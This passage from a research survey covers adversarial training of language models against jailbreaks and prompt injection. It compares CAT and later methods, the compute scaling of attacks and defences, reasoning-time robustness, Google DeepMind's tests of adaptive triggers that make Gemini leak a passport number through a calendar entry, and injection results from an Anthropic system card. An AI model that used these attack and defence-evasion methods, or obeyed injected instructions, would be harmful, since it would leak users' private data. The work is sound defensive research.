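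The formula is also a poor guide to how much a small ε should help. If all singular values are 1, raising ε from 0 to 1 halves the first term, but raising it from 0 to 0.05 lowers it by less than a thousandth of one percent. The theory gives a reason to expect an effect in the right direction, but doesn't explain why training with such small shifts worked as well as it did in the experiments.

### ER-CAT

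A very large singular value increases the sum above the line, and a very small one reduces the denominator, so both raise the limit on the error. Fu and Wang therefore add a penalty to CAT's loss that keeps the singular values close to their average σ̄:

β · Σ(σᵢ − σ̄)².

They compared this method, ER-CAT, with CAT on six models, using 100 harmful requests and five attempts per request. They measured usefulness with AlpacaEval, again using text-davinci-003 as the comparison model.

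| Model | Suffix success: none / CAT / ER-CAT | PAIR success: none / CAT / ER-CAT | Wins on AlpacaEval: none / CAT / ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6 / 12.6 / 16.4% | 64.4 / 7.8 / 16.0% | 76.9 / 36.7 / 65.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6 / 7.4 / 7.6% | 56.0 / 12.2 / 16.2% | 91.0 / 15.8 / 29.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0 / 23.6 / 15.6% | 24.2 / 13.4 / 4.6% | 86.7 / 67.5 / 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2 / 3.4 / 2.4% | 41.8 / 5.0 / 3.8% | 86.0 / 45.7 / 29.7% |
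| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2 / 20.6 / 16.8% | 46.2 / 15.2 / 13.6% | 91.1 / 77.1 / 74.1% |
| Gemma-2B | 41.8 / 18.0 / 16.0% | 21.0 / 4.4 / 3.6% | 64.0 / 41.8 / 40.4% |

Compared with CAT, ER-CAT kept far more of Vicuna's usefulness, with a modest loss of robustness. On Llama 2, it gained robustness and lost little usefulness. On Llama 3.1, it lost 16 points of usefulness and gained only about one point of robustness.

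These differences may come from the loss weights rather than the penalty on singular values. Fu and Wang gave the loss on harmful requests a weight of 0.5 in CAT but only 0.1 in ER-CAT. A lower weight by itself should make a model more useful and less robust, as happened with Vicuna and Mistral. Changing β between 0.2 and 1 had no consistent effect. A run with the lower weight and no penalty would separate the two explanations.

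After CAT, Mistral's wins fell from 91% to 16%, although Xhonneux's group had measured a loss of less than four points on MMLU for an earlier version of Mistral. The two groups trained different parts of the model and used different cut-offs, but MMLU's exam questions probably also miss much of the damage to ordinary answers.

### What later methods repair

CAT's weakness is that its training attacks keep the wording of the request, while PAIR changes it. MixAT, which Dékány and colleagues introduced in 2025, therefore combines shifted embeddings with attacks on the text itself, including paraphrased requests. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) describes MixAT's running time as comparable to CAT's.

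WARDEN, by Zhang and colleagues, leaves the attacks unchanged but changes how much each example counts. CAT averages the losses, so a few dangerous failures can have little effect when most cases are easy. WARDEN weights each example in proportion to exp(*L*/τ), where *L* is its loss and a smaller τ gives high-loss examples more weight. If three examples have losses of 1, 1 and 3, an average gives each a third of the weight. With τ at 10, the hard example gets 38%, and with τ at 1 it gets 79%. WARDEN can learn τ along with the model or recalculate it at every step. Either way, it can only emphasise failures that the attacks used in training produce.

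*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed for latent training by freezing the model and training only a small correction to the activations of the last 20 tokens. It also calculates the attack on a smaller copy of the model, which leaves out the quarter of the feed-forward neurons that matter least for the loss. The copy is useful only if attacks on it also work on the full model. Together, these changes reduced computation per step by an average of 29.6% compared with latent training of the full model. On the small Pythia-1.4B, removing a quarter of the neurons raised the success rate of suffix attacks from 26% to 33%, while removing half raised it to 89%. When the quarter was chosen at random, the success rate was 95%.

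They tested text classifiers, so a successful attack means a wrong label, for instance on a film review. That makes the results more relevant to guard classifiers than to chatbots. On Llama-3.1-8B, suffix attacks succeeded in 58% of cases after R2D2, 8% after CAT and 2% after full latent training. Training on vectors protected better against token-level attacks than training on tokens did, although R2D2 might have matched the other two with more training.

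The targeted attacks in these methods push towards a given harmful reply, so training covers a narrow range of failures. *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses an attack with no target. It adds several directions, one at a time, to the activations in an early layer and measures the average change each causes in a deeper layer across many harmful requests. These changes form the columns of a matrix *C*, and the attack chooses the directions that maximise its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. This favours changes that are large and different from one another. For example, two changes of length 1 give a norm of 1.41 if they are identical and 2 if they are at right angles.

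This objective does not include harm, so a direction might also produce nonsense. Chen and colleagues report that the attacks remained effective and that the harmful replies varied more in meaning. They also apply the directions to harmless requests and train the model to answer as the original would. This addresses a flaw in R2D2 and CAT, which attack only harmful requests, so the model can learn to refuse in response to any disturbance.

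Yi and colleagues address over-refusal after training instead. A linear classifier detects requests that only sound harmful, and the system moves their activations just far enough towards those of harmless requests. The classifier learns from these two kinds of request but not from truly harmful ones, so the system may also move the activations of some requests that the model should refuse.

### The results side by side

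The table gives success rates for suffix search, which all of these groups used. Each arrow points from the undefended model's rate to the trained model's.

| Method | Measured by | Model | Suffix success | Usefulness | Harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding and latent attacks | Sheshadri and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 19.7 → 0.9% | MMLU 63.8 → 61.3 | 99.8% |
| CAT | Zhang and colleagues | Zephyr-7B | 77.5 → 22.5% | MMLU 59.1 → 57.1 | 90% |
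| CAT, reweighted | same | Zephyr-7B | 77.5 → 12.5% | MMLU 59.1 → 56.7 | 100% |
| CAPO | same | Zephyr-7B | 77.5 → 22.5% | MMLU 59.1 → 58.2 | 97.5% |
| CAPO, reweighted | same | Zephyr-7B | 77.5 → 5% | MMLU 59.1 → 56.5 | 47.5% |
| MixAT | same | Zephyr-7B | 77.5 → 0% | MMLU 59.1 → 57.5 | 97.5% |
| MixAT, reweighted | same | Zephyr-7B | 77.5 → 0% | MMLU 59.1 → 57.4 | 100% |
| MixAT | same | Llama-3-8B | 10 → 12.5% | MMLU 64.9 → 63.5 | 90% |
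| MixAT, reweighted | same | Llama-3-8B | 10 → 5% | MMLU 64.9 → 63.5 | 100% |
| ER-CAT | Fu and Wang | Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2 → 2.4% | AlpacaEval 86.0 → 29.7 | not given |
| Low-rank correction | He and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, film reviews | 97 → 15% | Accuracy 98 → 98 | does not apply |

Only rows from the same group and model are comparable, and even those need care. Zhang and colleagues used 40 harmful requests, so the rise from 10% to 12.5% for MixAT on Llama 3 is a single request. They also downloaded the MixAT models but retrained CAT and CAPO themselves. They did not test PAIR, so we can't tell from these figures whether MixAT fixes the weakness that was most obvious in CAT.

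Reweighting made Zephyr trained with CAPO much more robust, but the model then refused about half of the harmless requests. On Llama 3, one reweighted version of CAT stopped every attack but answered only 65% of the harmless requests. These requests are the 40 from Xhonneux's group, such as explaining photosynthesis or baking a cake. Hardly any sound dangerous, so a high score on them shows little about how a model treats a harmless question about, say, poisons. Chen and colleagues use a harder set, OR-Bench, whose harmless requests closely resemble harmful ones.

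CAT's results vary widely even on a single model. On Llama 2, Xhonneux and colleagues reduced the success rate of suffix attacks from 42.5% to 5%, while Fu and Wang reduced it from 41% to 23.6%. Zhang and colleagues measured 32.5% without a defence, 32.5% with a CAT model they retrained, and 30% with one already available online. Different settings and small samples may explain part of the variation, but neither later group reproduced the near-complete protection that Xhonneux and colleagues reported.

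## How the cost of robustness changes with model size and attacker effort

The adversarially trained models described so far have at most 13 billion parameters, and most of the attackers had a fixed budget. The same training could require more or less computation as models grow, and an attacker who searches for longer might overcome the defence. Several groups have therefore started to measure how much computation attackers and defenders use.

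### Counting both sides in the same unit

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) attacked and trained ten Pythia models (an open research family from 2023) with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. They fine-tuned most of them as classifiers on tasks such as recognising spam, judging whether a film review is positive (IMDB), checking whether two passwords match (PasswordMatch) and finding the longer of two words (WordLength). Even a tiny model can learn most of these tasks, and a wrong label clearly shows that an attack has worked. They counted only inputs that the model had classified correctly before the attack.

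All three attacks add tokens to the end of the input. The random-token attack tries sets of ten random tokens until one works. Greedy coordinate gradient optimises ten tokens, and BEAST builds a string of 25 tokens one at a time.

To compare costs, they estimated the number of arithmetic operations. A model with *N* parameters needs about 2*N* operations per token to read a text and another 4*N* per token to calculate gradients, so training on *D* tokens takes about 6*ND*. Every Pythia model trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives

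pretraining compute ≈ 6 · *N* · 3 × 10¹¹ = 1.8 × 10¹² · *N*.

One step of greedy coordinate gradient on a 100-token input takes about 26,000*N* operations to test 128 candidates and calculate one gradient. Pretraining compute is also proportional to *N*, so one step uses about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ of the pretraining compute for Pythia models of every size, and 128 steps use about two millionths. The defender's total compute includes both training and the search for strings to train on.

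### Larger models learn more from each attack

Size alone doesn't reliably make a model robust. On film reviews, the greedy coordinate gradient attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and on the WordLength task size made no difference. Larger Qwen2.5 chat models refused harmful requests more reliably under attack, but their developers had given them safety training, which may explain the difference.

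In each round of adversarial training, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model on 200 training examples and added the attacked examples to a growing pool. They then trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought models of all sizes below 5%. Accuracy on clean text usually stayed the same or improved.

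Larger models needed fewer training rounds to reach a given level of robustness, so they learned more from each example. But each round takes more computation on a larger model, so larger models still needed more computation in total.

Larger models were also more robust when the attack string appeared in a new position. After adversarial training on strings at the end of the input, they kept most of their robustness against strings inserted 90% of the way through, while the smallest models improved slowly or not at all. The training didn't reliably help models of any size against strings at the beginning. An attacker may therefore gain more from moving the string than from searching longer for a better one.

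### Why the attacker still gains faster

More search steps raise the attacker's success rate smoothly. If ρ is the success rate and κ the compute spent on the attack, Howe and colleagues fit

log₁₀(ρ / (1 − ρ)) = *a* · log₁₀ κ + *b*.

While an attack's success rate ρ is small, it grows roughly as the attack compute κ to the power *a*. If *a* = 1, for instance, doubling the compute raises the success rate from 1% to about 2%. Adversarial training makes a given amount of attack compute less effective. On spam, an attack using 0.0001% of pretraining compute fooled Pythia classifiers half the time before adversarial training and less than 10% of the time after it, although the training used only 0.001% of pretraining compute.

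They then calculated how much an attacker must spend on one input to reach a 2% success rate, depending on how much the defender has spent on training. For a model of fixed size, the relation is roughly

attack compute needed ∝ (defence compute)*ˢ*,

and *s* was below 1 for every size. If *s* were 0.5, a defender who spent four times as much would only force the attacker to spend twice as much. If both sides quadrupled their spending, the attacker would come out ahead. The defender's position was worse still when the attack differed from the one used in training.

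These growth rates don't show which side uses more compute overall. The developer trains the model once, while an attacker who optimises a string for each input uses compute every time. The attacker's advantage also shrank as models got larger. Howe and colleagues suggest that attacking could eventually take more compute than defending if the trend continues, but this extrapolates from small classifiers. They trained on suffixes found by search, and note that training against attacks on embeddings or inner activations, which take much less compute, might shift the balance towards the defender.

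### The cost of stopping a fixed attack

In the preprint *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) reanalysed the Pythia data to estimate how much defence compute a classifier needs to keep the success rate of a 128-step attack at or below 10% without losing more than two points of accuracy. Canale publicly registered the method and decision rule before examining the results. The main analysis covers the spam task and eight model sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, with two training runs each.

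All 16 runs reached the target, and the compute they needed grew with model size *N* as *N*^0.60, with a 95% interval for the exponent of 0.42 to 0.78. A model ten times larger therefore needs about four times the defence compute. Its pretraining takes ten times as much compute, so the share spent on defence falls to about 40% of what it was. Over the whole range of sizes, defence compute fell from about 0.3% of pretraining compute to 0.03%. The number of training examples needed fell as *N*^−0.42, so a model ten times larger needs about 38% as many. Each example takes ten times as much compute to process, so total defence compute again rises about fourfold.

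The exponent was below 1 on the other three tasks too:

| Task | Exponent | 95% interval | Defence compute for a model ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 | × 4.0 |
| WordLength | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 | × 3.1 |
| PasswordMatch | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 | × 2.5 |
| IMDB | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.54 | × 2.2 |

After allowing for the number of analyses, Canale treats the WordLength result as undetermined.

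The result depends on training against a strong attack. Models trained on random tokens never reached the 10% target against greedy coordinate gradient, whatever their size. The attack's lowest success rates against these models were between 15% and 35%.

The exponents may also be too low. The smallest models trained for 60 rounds against attacks that strengthened slowly, and the largest for five rounds against attacks that strengthened quickly. This probably inflated the cost for small models and made the cost appear to rise more slowly with size. The four smallest models shared the same schedule, but their exponent of 0.25 has an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether the differing schedules lowered the other exponents. Weak evidence (p = 0.06) also suggests that the cost rises more steeply at larger sizes, so the curve may not predict the cost well for models with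 hundreds of billions of parameters.

Canale and Howe's group reach different-sounding conclusions from the same data because Canale keeps the attack at 128 steps while the model grows, whereas Howe and colleagues keep the model the same and let the attacker take more steps. Larger models help the defender because each attack step takes more compute. When a developer moves to a model ten times larger, the defence needs about four times as much compute, while the same 128-step attack needs ten times as much. Escalation on any one model helps the attacker, who can catch up with a doubling of defence compute by using less than twice as much attack compute.

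A larger model loses this advantage if the attacker can avoid searching on it, either by preparing suffixes on a smaller model or by using an attack that needs less compute.

### The same success rate at different prices

In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measured the cost of three attacks on chat models: greedy coordinate gradient; PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewriting the request; and JailBroken, which puts the request into one of eight fixed templates, such as a role play. Each attack had up to ten attempts at each of 200 harmful requests from HarmBench.

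They point out that a model that complies at once and a model that complies only on the tenth attempt would both have a success rate of 100%. They therefore plot the share of requests that have succeeded against the average compute spent per request. The table gives the compute, in trillions of operations, at which half the requests had succeeded, with the success rate after ten attempts in brackets. "Never" means that the attack didn't reach 50% within ten attempts.

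| Model | Greedy coordinate gradient | PAIR | JailBroken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20 (99%) | 16 (99%) | 8 (99%) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 174 (81%) | 34 (97%) | 13 (98%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 400 (73%) | 39 (97%) | 23 (94%) |
| Tulu3-8B, pretrained only | 59 (100%) | 11 (100%) | 9 (100%) |
| after supervised fine-tuning | never (31%) | never (42%) | 52 (50%) |
| after preference training | 521 (52%) | 80 (75%) | 41 (67%) |
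| after reinforcement learning | 504 (54%) | 72 (79%) | 26 (90%) |
| Qwen3-4B | never (36%) | 31 (98%) | 21 (86%) |
| Qwen3-4B with safety training | 189 (67%) | 45 (75%) | 25 (83%) |

Greedy coordinate gradient, which searches for an adversarial suffix, cost 20 times as much on the largest Qwen2.5 model as on the smallest, while JailBroken, which uses templates, cost only 2.8 times as much. On the 7B model, JailBroken succeeded more often than greedy coordinate gradient at about a seventeenth of the cost. A developer who looked only at the cost of suffix attacks would greatly overestimate how hard the 7B model is to jailbreak.

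The figure of 2.8 probably understates the effect of size. The compute counted for each attempt includes running a judge model with eight billion parameters, which takes the same amount whatever the target. Judging a reply from the 0.5B model takes roughly 100 times as much compute as writing it, according to the paper's formula and average text lengths. This fixed amount hides much of the difference in compute between small and large targets, but JailBroken's success rate also differed little between them, falling from 99% to 94%.

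More training didn't always make the models harder to attack. Tulu3, which has a published version for each training stage, was most robust after supervised fine-tuning. The two later stages, which train on preferred replies and then on answers that a program can check, reduced the effort every attack needed. The safety-trained Qwen3-4B resisted PAIR better than the original but was much weaker against suffixes. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to the safety training, which used attacks in natural language and didn't cover optimised strings. That could explain why the training didn't help against suffixes, but not why it made them more effective.

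The suffix attacks in this comparison were also very weak. They ran for ten steps of 128 candidates, a total of 1,280, which is about 0.5% of the number in a full-strength search. An attack that never reached 50% success here might easily do so with more steps. Some of the successes may also be requests that the model would have answered without an attack.

To test transfer, the researchers optimised suffixes on a small model and tried them on Qwen3-8B. The small model is Qwen2.5-0.5B in the results but Tulu3-8B in the description of the method. If it was Qwen, each search step took about a sixteenth of the compute of a step on the target. The suffixes succeeded on 15% of requests, and the rate levelled off after the first few steps. Attackers can therefore avoid much of the extra compute that a large model requires, but in this test they also lost most of their success. A longer search might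 have raised the success rate.

### More reasoning instead of more training

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a developer can let them do so for longer without retraining them. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether longer reasoning makes OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, harder to attack. In one test, the models had to solve arithmetic problems while ignoring a marked passage that the attacker controlled. For most attacks, the success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer, although they had no adversarial training for these tasks.

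The attack most relevant to token-level manipulation replaced tokens in the passage with freely optimised embeddings. Without a limit, these grew to more than 1,000 times the normal length, and a few were enough for the attack to succeed almost every time. When the researchers limited them to the average length of an ordinary embedding, longer reasoning made the attack less effective, but it still worked well with enough embeddings.

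Results on harmful requests were less consistent. Longer reasoning helped against a fixed set of jailbreaks, but when another model could rewrite the request and try again, it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues blame ambiguous rules more than poor robustness, because the rewritten request often no longer showed harmful intent, and answering it might not break OpenAI's policy. Human testers needed an average of 11 attempts to break o1-preview at the lowest reasoning level and 22.6 at the highest, with little difference between the three levels in the middle.

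Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found a similar pattern in 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. When they raised the limit on reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the share of injected instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to 75%. Qwen3-8B, however, refused about 70% of harmful requests whatever the limit. The prompt in the injection test told the model to ignore other instructions, so longer reasoning gave it more chance to apply a clear rule, whereas with harmful requests the model first has to decide whether the rule applies.

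Longer reasoning can also do harm if the attacker can read it. Suppose each token has a small chance *p* of revealing something forbidden. The chance that this happens at least once in *L* tokens is

1 − (1 − *p*)*ᴸ*.

If each reasoning token has an independent 0.01% chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe token is 1% for 100 tokens and about 80% for 16,000. When Wu and colleagues judged only the reasoning, one 14B model's robustness to injected instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% as the limit on reasoning length rose. This doesn't always matter, since an attacker who wants an agent to send an email gains nothing if the agent only thinks about sending it. It matters more when the reasoning contains a secret or the model can use tools while it reasons.

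Attackers can also try to shorten a model's reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that did this, and o1-mini was much more vulnerable to it than o1-preview. Developers can at least monitor for unusually short reasoning.

Reasoning may work best in models that already have adversarial training. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) used gradients to attack the pixels of images given to models. An instruction to ignore text in the image made the model with the most adversarial training much harder to attack, made little difference to one with less, and made one with none easier to attack. In a separate test, a 20-billion-parameter reasoning model gained little from longer reasoning until the researchers adversarially trained the part that processes images. They suggest that a model can follow a safety instruction only if it can still make sense of the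 attacked input. The same may be true of adversarial suffixes, but these experiments attacked only images.

Longer reasoning takes little compute to introduce, but running it can take a lot. The largest classifier in Canale's analysis needed about 0.03% of its pretraining compute for adversarial training, or 5.4 × 10⁸ operations per parameter. Writing 16,000 reasoning tokens takes about 32,000 operations per parameter, so the training used as much compute as about 17,000 answers with that much reasoning from a model of the same size. Adversarial training would probably take more compute for a chatbot than for a spam classifier, but on a popular service, extra reasoning on every prompt would still soon use more in total. Reasoning usually improves ordinary answers too, so a developer may already be using much of that compute.

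## Tests in which the attacker adapts to the defence

Most of the attacks described so far came from a search against an unprotected model or from a general method not adjusted to the defence. Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (May 2025) compared such attacks with adaptive ones on the same eight defences, including paraphrasing and a perplexity filter.

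### An instruction hidden in an invitation

In an indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim. Suppose a user asks Gemini to summarise a meeting invitation, and Gemini calls a function to fetch it. The outsider who wrote the invitation included an instruction to copy the user's passport number, which came up earlier in the conversation, into the shared calendar entry. If Gemini follows the instruction, it makes a second function call that the user never asked for, and the outsider can read the number.

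Updating a calendar is an ordinary task, so a model that refuses every harmful request may still carry out the instruction. The attacker knows neither the passport number nor the rest of the conversation, so they need one text, called a trigger, that works in many conversations.

Google DeepMind generated 2,000 artificial conversations per scenario, each with a different secret. The attacks optimised triggers on some of these conversations, and the researchers tested them on 500 others. An attack succeeded only if Gemini made the function call with the right secret. Three automated methods searched for triggers:

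- In Actor-Critic, one model proposes triggers and another suggests improvements, guided by the probability that Gemini makes the wanted call.
- Beam Search adds random tokens to a plain instruction and keeps those that raise this probability.
- TAP, the branching version of PAIR, sees only Gemini's replies and keeps the triggers that bring them closest to the wanted call.

Actor-Critic and Beam Search are grey-box attacks because they need Gemini's probabilities, while TAP is a black-box attack. The researchers report the success rate of each method's best trigger. Without a defence, these rates were 97%, 99% and 100% in the calendar scenario on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Creating a highly successful trigger cost less than $10.

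### Eight defences with and without adaptation

For the non-adaptive test, the researchers optimised triggers against the unprotected Gemini 2.0 and then switched on each defence. For the adaptive test, they optimised the triggers with the defence already in place. The last column of the table gives the highest of the six success rates in its row. Each of the other cells gives the non-adaptive rate followed by the adaptive one, in per cent.

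| Defence | Actor-Critic | Beam Search | TAP | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of attacks in the prompt | 46.2 → 59.8 | 34.4 → 66.6 | 67.6 → 98.4 | 98.4 |
| Spotlighting | 18.0 → 82.4 | 13.0 → 64.8 | 75.2 → 82.2 | 82.4 |
| Paraphrasing | 53.0 → 31.2 | 17.6 → 4.8 | 77.4 → 95.2 | 95.2 |
| Perplexity filter | 65.4 → 75.0 | 97.8 → 68.0 | 99.8 → 62.4 | 99.8 |
| Gemini checks for injections itself | 44.2 → 54.6 | 21.2 → 66.2 | 18.0 → 26.0 | 66.2 |
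| Second model checks the fetched text | 68.2 → 5.0 | 0.4 → 14.8 | 37.6 → 10.8 | 68.2 |
| Warning after the fetched text | 5.8 → 8.4 | 0.2 → 0.0 | 1.2 → 10.8 | 10.8 |
| Second model compares action and request | 0.2 → 0.0 | 0.4 → 0.4 | 0.4 → 3.0 | 3.0 |

Adaptive attacks succeeded at least as often as non-adaptive ones in 16 of the 24 comparisons. Adaptation weakened Spotlighting the most. This defence inserts a control token after every eight characters of the fetched text and tells the model not to trust instructions in text marked this way. Google DeepMind found that it works mainly by breaking up the tokenisation of the trigger, much as retokenisation does. The researchers expect it to work poorly in languages such as Chinese, where a single character can carry the meaning of a word.

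In the other eight comparisons, the adaptive attack did worse, although an attacker who knows more should never do worse. The researchers suspect that some defences give the search a noisy signal, so it gets stuck even though better triggers exist.

The searches also took different numbers of queries to find their best triggers. With paraphrasing, Beam Search found its best non-adaptive trigger after 100,150 queries to Gemini and its best adaptive one after 12,519. Actor-Critic found its best non-adaptive trigger after 1,040 queries and its best adaptive one after 12,240. These counts don't show how long each search could have continued, so the two rates in a cell don't isolate the effect of adaptation. A real attacker could try both kinds of trigger and use the better one, so the last column is the fairest measure of a defence.

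The perplexity filter let through 97.8% of attacks with Beam Search's non-adaptive trigger, although such a filter should detect random tokens. In an earlier test on Gemini 1.5, the filter had caught 69 to 75% of Beam Search attacks when set to flag 1% of harmless texts. The results probably differ because the table gives only the best trigger. The filter evaluates the trigger's text, which is the same in every conversation, so a trigger that passes once will pass every time. If the filter had an independent 75% chance of catching each of ten triggers, there would be a 94% chance that at least one got through.

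Similar failures occur beyond Gemini. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to defeat 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*, with success rates above 90% against most of them.

### Why fluent instructions get through

In tests in 2023, paraphrasing and perplexity filters both stopped most adversarial suffixes. Beam Search's triggers resemble those suffixes, and its adaptive version succeeded only 4.8% of the time against paraphrasing. TAP writes its triggers in ordinary language, so a faithful paraphrase preserves their meaning. When TAP ran its search through the paraphraser, it could keep the instructions that survived rewording, and its success rate rose from 77.4% to 95.2%. The perplexity filter also missed fluent triggers, catching none of the attacks from TAP or Actor-Critic on Gemini 1.5.

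Paraphrasing also looked much better on the older Gemini 1.5. In a non-adaptive test, it cut Actor-Critic's success rate from about 98% to 1% or less, compared with 53% on Gemini 2.0. The two tests used different scenarios, so the model may not be the only cause of the difference. But Google DeepMind observed that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack, and such models are also more likely to act on a reworded instruction.

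Changing single characters can also strengthen a fluent instruction. The researchers started with a weak trigger and made random changes to its capitals and vowels, keeping the best version each time. After 100 rounds, the trigger's success rate on held-out conversations had risen from 4% to 32%. A paraphraser might undo this gain by restoring normal spelling, but the researchers did not test that.

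The two most effective defences in the table don't look for odd text. One puts a warning after the fetched text, telling the model not to reveal private information. Similar advice placed before the fetched text was much less effective. However, the warning could interfere when a user wants to send their passport number to a travel agent.

The other defence uses a second model that receives only the user's request and Gemini's proposed action, not the attacker's text, and checks whether the action fits the request. Sending an email does not fit a request for a summary, however persuasive the trigger was. The check fails when the attacker wants something similar to what the user wants. If the user asks Gemini to forward some emails, an injection need only change the address. Google DeepMind did not measure how often this check blocks legitimate actions.

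### Training Gemini 2.5 on attacks

Google DeepMind then trained Gemini 2.5 to ignore injected instructions. The researchers prepared the data in three steps:

1. They generated varied conversations with many different tools and kinds of private information.
2. They used triggers from the three search methods as models for thousands more, and inserted those that worked into the conversations.
3. They added the warning to get safe replies from the model, and used the check on actions to discard any reply that still followed the attacker.

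What remained were replies that carried out the user's original request. Gemini 2.5 learned from them by supervised fine-tuning, together with reinforcement learning on attacked conversations. The email function appeared in the training data and the calendar function didn't, so the calendar scenario tests whether the training carries over to a new tool. The researchers ran the attacks afresh on Gemini 2.5:

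| Attack | Email: Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Actor-Critic | 66.2 → 40.8% | 96.8 → 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8 → 4.2% | 98.6 → 0% |
| TAP | 99.8 → 53.6% | 100 → 94.6% |

The average reduction is 47 percentage points, which Google DeepMind gives as "approximately 47%", but it varied widely between attacks. Beam Search's average fell from 87% to 2%, while the average for the two methods that write fluent instructions fell only from 91% to 62%. As with R2D2, the training protected far better against odd tokens than against ordinary language. But this training data included fluent attacks, so a lack of fluent examples can't fully explain the difference.

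The table also compares two generations of Gemini, which differ in much more than adversarial training. Testing a version of Gemini 2.5 trained without the adversarial data would have shown how much the training contributed. The researchers suspect that the training's effect on fluent attacks looks smaller than it was, because Gemini 2.5 is more capable and may be easier to persuade.

On 1,799 prompts with triggers optimised against Gemini 2.0, the attack success rate was 92% on that model but 18% on Gemini 2.5. The researchers write that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had tested it only with these old triggers.

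Another test combined the trained model, Gemini 2.5, with the warning. In the calendar scenario, TAP succeeded 94.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5 alone, 10.8% against Gemini 2.0 with the warning, and 6.2% against Gemini 2.5 with the warning. The combination worked best, but the warning accounts for most of the protection. The last two figures each come from a single best trigger, so another run of the search could easily change the 4.6-point gap between them.

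### The dispute over lost capability

Google DeepMind disputes the view that adversarial training always makes models worse, and says that developers can train models this way "without noticeable degradations in model performance on other tasks". Its published evidence is Gemini 2.5's score of 1392 on LMArena, a public ranking based on people's votes between pairs of replies. The score matched those of other leading models at the time, but it doesn't show whether Gemini 2.5 would have been better without the training.

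Academic groups have mostly compared the same model before and after training. The damage ranged from a small drop in Llama 3's exam scores (Sheshadri and colleagues) to a collapse in Mistral's answer quality (Fu and Wang). These comparisons are more direct, but they cover small open models, briefly fine-tuned by groups with far less data and computing power than Google.

Both results could be right, because the training tasks differ. Academic training against jailbreaks usually rewards refusals, which encourages over-refusal. In Google DeepMind's data, the correct reply to an attacked prompt is whatever the user asked for, so no single stock reply is correct for every prompt. Gemini also generated the replies itself, which kept them close to its normal behaviour. The more likely side effect is that the model ignores instructions in a document when the user wants it to follow them, as with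 an installation guide. Votes on general chat replies would reveal little about this problem.

### Results from 2026

Later academic work still finds large gaps in protection when the attacker differs from the one used in training. *AdvSim2Real* (2026) trained web agents against attackers that learned alongside them. Before this training, the agent completed 75% of its tasks without an attack, 48% against those attackers and 23% against Kimi-K3, a large commercial model. Training raised the last figure by only 7.7 points, even though Kimi-K3 could make just one injection per task. *TRACER* (2026), another training method, claims robustness only to known attacks and others of the same families, and recommends additional safeguards while the agent runs.

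Anthropic has published some of the most detailed figures of any developer. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 covers three settings in which an agent might encounter a prompt injection. The percentages below are shares of all attempts, and the numbers in brackets are scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. All results are for models that reason before acting.

| Setting | Scenarios × attempts | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 with safeguards |
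|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40 × 200 | 7.03% (23) | 0.56% (13) | 0.18% (4) |
| Computer use | 14 × 200 | 7.14% (7) | 0.54% (1) | 0.25% (1) |
| Browser | 129 × 10 | 31.5% (81) | 3.70% (11) | 0% (0) |

A success rate averaged over all scenarios can make an agent look safer than it is. In the computer-use test, 0.54% of 2,800 attempts succeeded. That is about 15 successes, all in one of the 14 scenarios, where an attacker would get through about once in 13 tries.

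The coding result probably overstates Opus 5's robustness, because Anthropic used an automated attacker that had learned on the same scenarios but against earlier models. A similar test made Gemini 2.5 look so robust at 18%. In the computer-use test, the attacker optimised directly against the test cases, so the drop from seven broken scenarios to one is better evidence, although there were only 14 scenarios. For the browser test, professional testers wrote the attacks, and Anthropic kept the environments out of training.

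The safeguards are probes that inspect whatever a tool returns and, in the browser, a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. No injection got past both in 129 browser environments, but about 2% of such environments could still be vulnerable. The probes' benefit depends on the model. In coding, they blocked about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against Opus 5, but they only reduced the success rate against Claude Mythos 5 from 0.45% to 0.41%. For the older Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported a drop from 8.0% to 1.4% in browser tests with 100 attempts per environment.

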